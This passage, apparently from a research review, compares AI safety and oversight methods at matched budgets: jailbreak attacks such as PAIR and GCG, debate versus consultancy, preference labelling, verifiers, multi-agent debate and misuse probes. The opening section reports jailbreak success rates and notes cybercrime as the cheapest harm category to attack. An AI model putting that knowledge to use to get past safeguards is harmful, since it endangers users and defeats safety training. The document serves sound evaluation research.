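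Comparing models of the same size removes the main distortion in FLOPs. The three trained versions of Tulu 3 all have 8 billion parameters, and they rank in the same order on both measures against JailBroken and PAIR. SFT is the hardest to break, followed by DPO and then RLVR, so here the additional stages of training made the model easier to attack.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of resource. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. Within ten queries, PAIR succeeded 75% of the time against the safety-trained version and 98% against the original, and it needed more compute to reach 50% success against the safety-trained version. GCG succeeded 67% of the time against the safety-trained version and 36% against the original, so it reached 50% only against the safety-trained version. Whether effort is measured in queries or FLOPs, the safety-trained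 version was more robust to PAIR and less robust to GCG.

The winner can also change with the amount of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the original Qwen3 4B resisted the PAIR attack better than SafeRL on small compute budgets but worse on larger ones.

An overall figure can also hide weak areas. For SafeRL, the compute JailBroken needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold across types of harm on HarmBench, and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment. A developer worried mainly about cybercrime should therefore rank defences separately on cybercrime requests.

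## Oversight methods compared by argument length, labels and inference compute

Oversight methods, like attacks, use model calls and FLOPs, but they also use a judge's attention. A human judge can read only a limited amount, so debate researchers often limit how much text the judge sees rather than the compute used to produce it.

### Equal text for the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of debate and consultancy with human participants. It used hard questions about science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. In consultancies, the expert was assigned the correct answer half the time.

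Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation. The consultant's limits were twice as high, at 1,500 and 500, so the judge could get the same amount of text per round from one consultant as from two debaters. Judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The experts did not use their full allowance. The two debaters together averaged 1,319 characters per round and a consultant averaged 1,004, but debates lasted an average of 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Multiplying these averages gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so extra reading can't explain debate's lead. The paper describes debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but the ratio of characters is closer to 90%.

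Doubling the consultant's limits still left several things unequal. A debate needs two experts who know the story. It also always gives the judge a case for the correct answer, which a consultancy does only half the time. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, but a dishonest consultant could choose quotations that hid the truth. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The judges also agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder, so equal text may not take equal time to judge.

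The study used one pair of length limits, so we can't tell how the gap would change with longer or shorter arguments. Longer sessions might have helped debate more than consultancy. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or straight after changing sides, before the other debater could reply. At most 12% of the wrong consultancy verdicts had this problem. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

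### More rounds and more drafts

Kenton and colleagues used language models in every role and tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, but it did less well against a judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On text tasks with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and lowered the accuracy of the other two judges. For three of the four judges, debate therefore used many more model calls on these tasks for no clear gain. Judges did better when they could read the hidden article themselves than with any arguments,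 so a supervisor with time to read the source may not need a debate.

The group also varied how much computation went into a debate. In the standard version, each of the two debaters wrote four drafts of every speech and submitted the most persuasive one, for a total of 24 drafts over three rounds. Using only one round reduces the total to eight, and writing only one draft per speech reduces it to six. Neither change made much difference to accuracy, and a one-round consultancy did about as well as a three-round one. Debate's extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over consultancy.

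The random assignment of sides is a more likely explanation. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win over this kind of consultancy shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. They also see no obvious way to correct for differences in how much information the judge receives. They instead score a method by how much more the judge believes a model defending the truth than a model defending a falsehood. If the judge gives these two models probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In a small test on 100 mathematics questions, debate had the highest score and consultancy did worse than the judge alone. However, changing the metric can't show which method is better at equal length.

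Kenton's group also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with consultancy than with the equivalent form of debate. Consultancy came out ahead because the consultant was usually right, not because of a difference in resources. When the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer, judges detected the error much more often in debate than in consultancy.

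### Two consultants for two debaters

A fairer baseline gives the judge a consultant for each answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried this in two ways. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge assesses the two consultants separately and the experimenters average the results. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together. The consultants never see each other's arguments.

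The group trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a version of GPT-4 Turbo acting as the judge. The test used 433 questions from the same collection as the 2023 study.

| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, assessed separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, read together | 75% |
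| Debate | Two speeches for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Giving the judge both sides closed seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. The remaining two points amount to about nine questions and may not come from the debaters' replies, since one-round debates, which contain no replies, led to verdicts just as accurate as two-round debates did.

The effect of training is a separate reason to prefer debate to consultancy. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by four points, although nobody rewarded them for making the judge accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make their judge more accurate. A comparison that matches only the amount of text the judge reads would not show this difference.

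Human judges may benefit less from seeing both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half read its arguments for both answers before talking to it freely. Overall, they did no better than people who only had the conversation, although they did better on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. The study had no debate condition, so it doesn't show whether letting the two sides reply to each other would have helped.

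### A critic, another consultant or a stronger judge

In the 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge labeled a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect, as a developer might to produce training rewards. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's F1 on correct answers and on incorrect ones, so a judge that labels every answer correct scores badly. The group tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on grid puzzles.

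Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points on one programming pairing and by 14.0 and 15.7 points on the two puzzle pairings. It showed no clear gain on the other two programming pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked fewer answers itself once it had the critic's assessment.

The group ran its double-consultancy test on only two of the five pairings, both on programming, so the test covers one of the three gains. The table shows how the stronger model in that pairing, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, did with two judges. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

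| What the judge reads | 35-billion-parameter judge | 122-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| The answer and one consultant's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Two consultants, each with its own answer | 71.7 | – |
| The answer and a critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| A full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Adding a second consultant raised the score by about two points, which could be chance, and debate still led by about 12 points. On the other pairing, where debate had shown no gain, adding a second consultant lowered the score by 5.6 points. Nobody has repeated the two puzzle results with a second consultant, so debate's gains there may partly come from its extra computation.

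Double consultancy closed most of the gap in Arnesen's study but very little in Elasky's, probably because the two studies use the name for different baselines. Arnesen's second consultant had to argue for the opposite answer. Elasky's second consultant wrote and defended its own answer, which could be the same as the first, and nobody checked either answer for mistakes. Two baselines with the same number of speakers can therefore give the judge different amounts of opposing evidence.

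The full debate did no better than the critic's opening alone, so a team could drop the later speeches and save computation and reading time. A larger judge also improved the labels. It cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3, almost entirely by raising the consultancy score. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions cut the lead to 7.3 points.

These scores allow a rough comparison between adding a critic and using a larger judge. The smaller judge with a critic scored 84.6, and the larger judge alone scored 80.1. Each option needs one call to the 122-billion-parameter model, and the critic option also needs a call to the smaller judge. If the two large calls use similar numbers of tokens, the critic is worth the small amount of extra compute. When the judge stands in for a human supervisor, a larger judge may not be available.

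These debate studies compared one round with two or three, or openings with full debates, and mostly found no difference in accuracy. None measured accuracy across a wide range of text or token budgets, so we don't know whether consultancy would catch up with debate if it had several times as much text.

### Preference labels

Developers often train a model on human preferences by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. The budget is then the number of comparisons people can make. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated ways of allocating budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons.

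The experiment used 100 items with hidden values and simulated people who usually preferred the item with the higher value but made more mistakes, or called a tie, when the values were close. Each method chose which pairs to compare and then estimated the values. Its score was the correlation between its estimates and the hidden values.

The standard method compares random pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring item i to item j is

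P(i over j) = e^v(i) ÷ (e^v(i) + e^v(j))

Here v is an item's value. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. *Borda-Copeland* compares every item with every other and counts wins, so one full pass over 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons. *Swiss InfoGain*, the researchers' own method, works in rounds, like a chess tournament. After each round it picks pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, because an easily predicted result adds little information. It does this by favoring pairs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This quantity is highest when p is one half.

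| Total comparisons | Result |
|---|---|
| About 500 to 15,000 | Swiss InfoGain leads over most of the range |
| Above 15,000 | Borda-Copeland clearly leads |
| Above 17,500 | Bradley-Terry also passes Swiss InfoGain |
| 20,000 | Bradley-Terry matches Borda-Copeland |

The size of the budget causes these ranking reversals. The first crossing point is approximate because Borda-Copeland runs only in whole passes of 4,950 comparisons. Three passes take 14,850 comparisons and four take 19,800.

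Swiss InfoGain also stops when it runs out of informative pairs, on average before 2,500 comparisons. At a budget of 15,000, it has therefore used about a sixth as many comparisons as the other methods. A team with 15,000 comparisons available could run several tournaments and average the results. That would better test which method makes the best use of a large budget.

Counting comparisons may also make Swiss InfoGain look more efficient than it is. It picks close pairs, which people may take longer to judge, so equal numbers of comparisons need not take equal hours. It also has to wait for each round's results before choosing the next pairs, while random pairs can all go out to annotators on the first day. A team with a deadline and many annotators could reasonably choose the random method even if it needs more labels.

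The simulation estimates values for 100 items, but in practice developers use the labels to train a reward model that has to score outputs nobody has compared. The best set of pairs to label could be different for that purpose.

### Checking answers or sampling more of them

A developer can use more computation to check each answer instead of paying for more labels. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a proposed solution and then gives a verdict. Averaging several verdicts gives a more reliable score. The simplest alternative is *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, which samples many solutions and picks the most common answer without checking any of them.

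Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal numbers of solutions and at equal compute. The same model wrote and checked the solutions, so they could measure compute in units of one solution:

compute = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Majority voting uses no checks, so V = 0. Checks by specially trained verifiers were twice as long as solutions (λ = 2), so a solution with 32 checks took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units.

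With 32 checks per solution, a trained verifier based on Llama 3.1 8B matched majority voting with a quarter of the solutions (g = 4), but it used 65 times as much compute per solution (c = 65). It would therefore need about 65 ÷ 4, or 16, times as much compute to match voting. This meets the earlier condition for a reversal, with the number of solutions in place of width, because the verifier wins at equal solutions and loses at equal compute. Using fewer checks per solution reduced the compute needed to eight times that of voting.

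Verifiers beat voting at large compute budgets. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The table shows how much compute verifiers needed, relative to voting, to match voting's best score and to reach the improvement in the last column.

| Model and task | To match voting | To beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school competition mathematics | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder competition mathematics | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
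| Qwen2.5 7B, school competition mathematics | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school competition mathematics | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, harder competition mathematics | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, graduate-level science | – | 256× | 2.5% |

Some of these improvements are tiny. The 2.5% gain on the science test amounts to fewer than two of its 64 questions. The large gain on harder mathematics is more convincing, and it makes sense because voting fails when most of the sampled solutions are wrong, while a good verifier can still pick out a rare correct one.

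The crossing point depended a good deal on the quality of the verifier. Trained verifiers reached the same score as untrained ones with up to 16 times less compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train them, including the compute GPT-4o used to write example checks. The formula also counts only the tokens a model writes, not the solutions a verifier has to read. Counting both training and reading would make voting look better, especially for a team with few problems to solve.

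A team that uses a verifier has to divide its compute between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B, Singhi et al. found that the best number of solutions grew as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a team should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. A comparison that uses 32 checks per solution at every budget puts the verifier at a disadvantage when compute is scarce.

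### Debate among agents

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote. The purpose is to get better answers, and there is no weaker judge to convince, so a failure would not show that debate is a poor way to supervise a stronger model. But comparisons with a single agent raise the same problem as consultancy does, because a group uses far more computation.

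Much of the benefit of debate between models comes from majority voting. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), majority voting among copies of Qwen2.5 7B raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% with no discussion. The paper credits voting with most of the gains that others had attributed to debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent samples from the same model. Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on three tasks, but it had no lead over a majority vote of the nine samples on two of them and scored 2.3 points lower on the third, a test of common sense. Most of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange, so the third round added computation but little further benefit.

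Nine responses in a debate also take more tokens than nine independent ones, since each agent reads the others' responses. The winner can depend on whether researchers count these extra tokens. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a paper on inferring unstated product attributes, debate beat majority voting when each method made ten model calls. The two methods did not use equal numbers of tokens, and the paper advises readers to decide whether the extra context is worthwhile.

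Researchers who matched tokens mostly found the opposite. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well or better. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the groups get more compute.

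The most detailed test comes from Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*. They gave each agent a fixed number of tokens, or window, for reading and writing together. Ignoring a small overhead, an agent in a group of n can use this many tokens to think:

window − question − (n − 1) × length of one message

Suppose the question takes 100 tokens and each message takes 250. Each of four debaters must read the question and the other three messages, which take 850 tokens in total, while an independent sample reads only the question. With a window of 1,200 tokens, a debater has 350 left for thinking and an independent sample has 1,100. With a window of 6,000, they have 5,150 and 5,900. The debater's reading takes up about 71% of the smaller window and 14% of the larger one.

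The experiments covered five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks, in 980 combinations of window and group size. A majority vote over independent samples matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, but much of that lead came from groups with almost no tokens left for reasoning. Without those groups, the lead was 13.7 points. By 6,000 tokens it was under one point. For Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics, the lead stayed indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000 tokens.

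The two budget curves therefore meet without crossing. Debate would win only if reading other agents' answers raised the accuracy an agent can reach by more than the reduced room for thinking lowered it. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect directly in four combinations of model and task and found that it was small and sometimes negative. They also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues that found the opposite order when each agent had a separate context. The choice of resource would explain that reversal, which fits the call-matched result in *MADIAVE*.

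Averages can hide large differences between questions and models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave voting and debate the same compute limit and found debate only slightly ahead, because losses on other questions offset many of its wins. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), the small model Ministral 3 8B scored 20.7% on hard arithmetic problems when copies of it debated, 24.7% when it gave a single answer, and 48.3% when each copy corrected its own work without seeing the others'. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction.

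A single agent's ability may matter as much as the budget. *PACE* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 tool-using agent set-ups. The advantage of a group over a single agent shrank as the underlying model improved, and became a disadvantage once the model's baseline performance passed about 45%. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much stronger models would gain from working in a group.

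### Probes and classifiers

The gap in computation is far larger between two ways of detecting misuse. A developer can run a language model on each conversation to classify it as harmful or harmless, or use an *activation probe*, which uses the activations that the main model has already computed. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

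For a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, the probe takes about 8,200 FLOPs per token. A classifier with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, roughly two million times as many, and even one with half a billion parameters takes more than 100,000 times as many. Matching inference compute would be pointless, since a classifier limited to the probe's compute could read almost nothing. These figures don't show which method detects more misuse, so a useful test would set the same false-alarm rate for both and report how much misuse each detects and how much compute it uses.

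A probe and a classifier can also work together. As an invented example, suppose a probe sends the most suspicious 1% of conversations to a classifier, and these include 90% of all misuse. If the classifier detects 95% of the misuse it receives, the pair catches 85.5% of all misuse, using about 1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every conversation. Running it on every conversation would catch 95%. However good the classifier is, the pair can't catch misuse that the probe misses.

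Other resources could favour the classifier. A probe needs labelled examples for training, whereas a developer can instruct an existing language model to classify conversations. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe, and outsiders without access to the activations can't use one. As with SAEs, this setup work matters little to a company that monitors one heavily used model. For an auditor checking a few thousand conversations from several companies, however, it could outweigh the compute a probe saves.

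## Testing whether a winner survives a change of budget

Many of the reversals in the earlier sections appeared only because someone compared the same two methods in a second way. Researchers can check for reversals from the start by testing both methods at several budgets for each of at least two resources.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the winner between two optimizers stays the same when the budget changes. Optimizers are the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. AdamW is the usual choice, and Muon is a newer alternative that does more arithmetic per update. Neither is a safety method, but the study includes nearly every step that a comparison of safety methods needs.

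### The steps in order

Researchers should start by choosing the metric and the smallest difference that would matter. If they choose after seeing test results, they may drift towards the metric that suits their own method. Akhtar's group fixed its settings and analysis rules before opening the test data, then scored each finished model once. It counted Muon as ahead only from the point where Muon's loss stayed at least 1% lower for the rest of the run.

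Every run should log everything it uses, including examples, FLOPs, running time, peak memory, calls to other models and the number of settings tried. One set of runs can then support several comparisons. Akhtar's group recorded loss against both data and training time. Muon did better on all four tasks at equal data, but at equal time it did better only on the two image tasks, while AdamW did better on the two language tasks. The result changed because updates took 56 to 70% of the logged training time with Muon and only 6 to 9% with AdamW.

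The next step is to compare the methods at three or more budgets for each of at least two resources. The range should include small budgets, because a method with a large overhead can lose at those and win at larger ones. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) tests a way of training language models that adds about 24% overhead to ordinary training for screening and checks. The method had the lowest average score at 0.8 times its default budget and the highest from 1.0 upwards.

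Each method should also be free to divide a budget in its own way. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared ways of choosing a subset of training images. With a tenth of one dataset, a method called Herding beat random choice by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long. When Liu and Han matched total time and let each method use its best tested subset size and run length, either random sampling or training on all the images won at each of the 16 budgets.

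Researchers need to tune each method at each budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fair tuning as a comparable opportunity to perform well, which doesn't require identical settings. When methods do share a setting, its value can decide the winner. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for *unlearning*, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. The method RMU clearly beat KL Min when both used a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin when both used 0.00005.

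A simple rule is to give every method the same number of tries, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) did in one unlearning test with nine runs each. This doesn't guarantee equal tuning, because one method may have more settings to search. But when tries are unequal, a method with ten would usually beat an identical method with one. If a share F(y) of randomly drawn settings score y or less, the best of k tries scores y or less with probability F(y)ᵏ. The median best score from ten tries therefore beats about 93% of settings, while the median score from one try beats half.

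Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, recommend plotting the best score so far against the number of settings tried, with a confidence band. In their data, two samples of 25 tries led to opposite conclusions about whether one text classifier ever overtook another. They call the evidence strong only if the two methods' bands do not overlap over a substantial part of the curve. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found a similar problem in continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. Most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 tries, but the ranking of methods took more tries to settle.

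After tuning, researchers should rerun each method with several random seeds, which fix chance factors such as the starting weights. Using the same seeds for both methods allows paired comparisons. Le used five seeds and notes that his exact test could not reach the usual 5% threshold with so few. Even if one method wins with every seed, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. With six seeds, the same result would lower it to 2/2⁶, or about 0.031.

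The budget curves then show where the lead changes. Researchers can put an interval around a crossing point by calculating it for each seed, or by resampling the seeds thousands of times and recalculating it each time. They should also report the exchange rate and the Pareto front. *Forget What Comes Next* draws its front over every setting tried, because the rule for picking one setting per method can change the ranking.

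### When only one sweep is affordable

A team with compute for one sweep should vary the resource that its users will run out of first and log the others. It can then plot the same runs against a second resource, although it will have to interpolate between budgets.

The best use of any leftover compute is to give the losing method as much of the second resource as the winner used. If a new method wins at equal data but takes four times as long, the team can run the older method for four times as long, on more data or with a larger model. If the older method now wins, the team has found a reversal, even if it doesn't know where the curves cross. If the older method still loses, extra time alone is unlikely to explain the new method's win at that budget.

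Repeat seeds are most useful at the smallest and largest budgets, because if the same method clearly wins at both, the ranking is less likely to reverse at budgets in between.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants a classifier that detects harmful conversations. The team measures the percentage of harmful conversations detected when the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Method A trains on each labelled conversation once and processes 4,000 per GPU-hour. Method B also trains on reworded copies, so it processes 1,000 per GPU-hour. Neither method gains from repeating conversations. The team gives both methods the same number of tuning tries at each budget, then runs each with six seeds. The table shows average scores.

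| Budget | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 conversations | 60 | 68 | B |
| 8,000 conversations | 66 | 75 | B |
| 16,000 conversations | 71 | 80 | B |
| 4 GPU-hours | 71 | 68 | A |
| 8 GPU-hours | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| 16 GPU-hours | 77 | 80 | B |

Method B's three training sizes serve both comparisons, because it takes four hours to process 4,000 conversations. Method A needs five sizes, from 4,000 to 64,000 conversations. That makes 48 final runs, of which 36 belong to the equal-time comparison:

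| Seed | 4 hours, A / B | 8 hours, A / B | 16 hours, A / B | Curves cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 / 68 | 76 / 75 | 77 / 80 | 9.5 hours |
| 2 | 71 / 69 | 75 / 76 | 77 / 81 | 6.3 hours |
| 3 | 69 / 66 | 73 / 73 | 77 / 80 | 8.0 hours |
| 4 | 73 / 69 | 76 / 75 | 79 / 81 | 10.1 hours |
| 5 | 69 / 67 | 74 / 75 | 76 / 79 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 72 / 69 | 76 / 76 | 76 / 79 | 8.0 hours |

With seed 1, A leads by one point at 8 hours and trails by three at 16. On a logarithmic time scale, the curves cross a quarter of the way between those budgets, at 8 × 2^¼, or 9.5 hours. The six crossing points average 8.0 hours, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 9.7.

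Method B takes four times as long per conversation as method A, so c = 4 in the reversal condition. With 8,000 conversations, B scores 75. A needs 32,000 to reach that score, so g is also 4 and the methods tie at equal time. With 4,000 conversations for B, g is about 2.6, so A wins at equal time. With 16,000, B scores 80, which A doesn't reach even with 64,000, so g is above 4 and B wins.

The Pareto front for conversations, hours and score contains all three of B's training sizes and A's three smallest. A's largest is not on the front because B scores higher in the same 16 hours with a quarter of the conversations. A's second largest is excluded because B matches its average score in 8 hours with fewer conversations, though there are too few runs to show that the tie is exact.

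If labelled conversations are scarce, the team should choose B. If they are plentiful, it should choose A for runs under about 6 hours and B for runs of about 10 to 16 hours. The data don't show which method is better for runs of 6 to 10 hours, and the team has no evidence about runs longer than 16 hours.

### Common faults and how they show

*Winning by Peeking* gave three model-selection systems a limit of 60 seconds each but did not enforce it. The researchers' own system, Orcetra, appeared to win on 57% of 513 datasets. However, it checked the time only between candidate models and took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

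The researchers repeated the test on 143 datasets with an external deadline and equal processor shares. They also stopped Orcetra from choosing its model on the test data. Its share of wins on those datasets fell from 59% to 34%, and it no longer clearly beat either rival. The researchers attribute about five points of the fall to using test data and most of the rest to unequal computation. A column of measured times would have shown the overrun.

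**Settings reused at another budget.** Akhtar's group tuned its language models on runs of 1,000 steps and used the same settings for runs of 5,000. Other settings may have worked better for the longer runs. One warning sign in a paper is a single list of settings for every budget. Another is a best setting at the edge of the range tried, because a better one may lie beyond it.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can matter. Several papers had compared new optimizers with AdamW run at a learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, as large a speedup as many of the new optimizers were said to provide.

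Full tuning at every budget may take too much compute. Wen's group tuned at 12 smaller combinations of model size and data, then fitted a trend to predict the best settings for larger ones. For AdamW on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search.

In 2019, the TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that this figure came from the checkpoint with the best test score. Plain adversarial training scored 48.6% at the end of its run but 56.8% at its own best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint only for TRADES would therefore have given it a lead of about eight points.

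Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how tuning on test data affects rankings by comparing eight models on each of five tasks. When one model was tuned on test data and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When every model was tuned on test data, only two did, and both were too close to their neighbours to separate. Tuning every model on test data therefore mostly preserves the ranking, though it still inflates the reported accuracy.

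Unlearning is a partial exception. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) accepts tuning on the data a developer wants to remove, since the developer will have that data before release. This makes sense for removing a list of passwords, but it is not enough for removing knowledge of the Tokyo Tower, because the model must also fail to recognise photographs the developer never used. Chew's group therefore tests on unseen examples.

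If a method's score is still rising when its run ends, the comparison applies only to that budget. Even then, the run's learning-rate schedule should be set to finish at that budget. Wen's group found that two optimizers' curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so comparing them before the schedule ends can rank them wrongly.

This may affect Akhtar's language results. Both optimizers ran for the same number of steps, but in the time AdamW took to finish, Muon got less than halfway through and its learning rate was still high. At that point, AdamW's loss was only 3.6% lower on the smaller model and 0.7% lower on the larger. Muon might have closed those gaps if its runs had been planned for the shorter time.

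But longer training does not always help. When Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs without generated images, performance peaked at about epoch 86, so run length needs tuning like any other setting.

Sometimes one method can't use the whole budget. Some of the optimizers in Le's comparison test only two altered networks per update. On one task, they would have needed about 5.1 million updates to use the full budget, but Le gave them 3,180, so they used less than 0.1% of it. Researchers should report how much the method used and try using the rest in other ways, such as restarts or a larger model. If none helps, the method's curve should stay flat from the point where it stops improving.

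### Questions for a published comparison

A reader who has only the paper can ask:

- How much of each resource did each method use, including preparation?
- How many settings did the researchers try for each method, and did they search again at each budget?
- Which data did they use to choose the reported settings and checkpoint?
- Was either method still improving when its run ended?
- How many seeds did they use, and is the gap larger than the variation between them?
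- Does the paper contain enough information to rescale the result to another resource?

Rescaling requires the baseline's scores at several budgets. For models of a given size, Wen's group fits a curve, αD^(−B) + β, to the baseline's loss, where D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. The group then solves for the number of tokens the baseline would need to match the new method's loss. It divides this number by the new method's token count to get g, and compares g with c, which here is the ratio of the two methods' times per token.

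The value of c may differ between laboratories. Wen's group found that Muon needed about 1.3 times fewer tokens than AdamW on small language models, and cited evidence that good code can keep Muon's extra time per step below 10%. With those figures, Muon wins at equal time. But in Akhtar's language tests, Muon processed data at only 38 to 47% of AdamW's speed, which puts c between 2.1 and 2.7, so a 1.3-fold saving in tokens would be far too small for Muon to win at equal time.

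Extrapolating results beyond the tested model sizes is also unreliable. In Wen's tests, the largest saving over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion, and the fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Start-up time can also grow unpredictably. The fixed part of Herding's selection took about 234 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19,518 seconds on ImageNet, or 83 times as long for 26 times as many images. Scaling the CIFAR-10 time by the number of images would have underestimated the ImageNet time by more than a factor of three.

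## How often reported rankings reverse

No published survey appears to give a reversal rate for AI safety methods. The closest is Emadi's *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), which reviews AI scaling studies published up to September 2026. It covers language-model systems in general and neither counts the studies nor pools their results. It finds that studies repeatedly leave resource use out of their comparisons, which can hide a reversal.

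*SafetyRepro* is more relevant to AI safety but doesn't vary budgets. It compares models on alignment benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and XSTest, and finds that changing the prompt template, decoding settings or scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models.

Readers can still make their own counts from the few studies that publish full tables.

### A rule for counting

One count covers one pair of methods, one metric and two budgets. The two budgets can be different amounts of the same resource, or they can match the methods on different resources. Each pair then gets one of three results:

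- **Reversed:** one method clearly wins under the first budget and the other clearly wins under the second.
- **Same winner:** one method clearly wins under both.
- **Unresolved:** under at least one budget, the methods tie or the difference is within error.

If a study publishes 95% intervals, a win counts as clear here only when the two intervals don't overlap. This is a strict test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Some pairs with real reversals or repeat wins will therefore be classed as unresolved.

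Researchers disagree about whether the reversal rate should count ties (unresolved pairs) in the total. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) includes them, while *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) excludes them. If 3 of 27 pairs reverse and 8 are unresolved, the rate is 11% with ties included and 16% with ties excluded, so it is safest to report the number of reversed, unresolved and total pairs.

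### Attacks measured by queries and by compute

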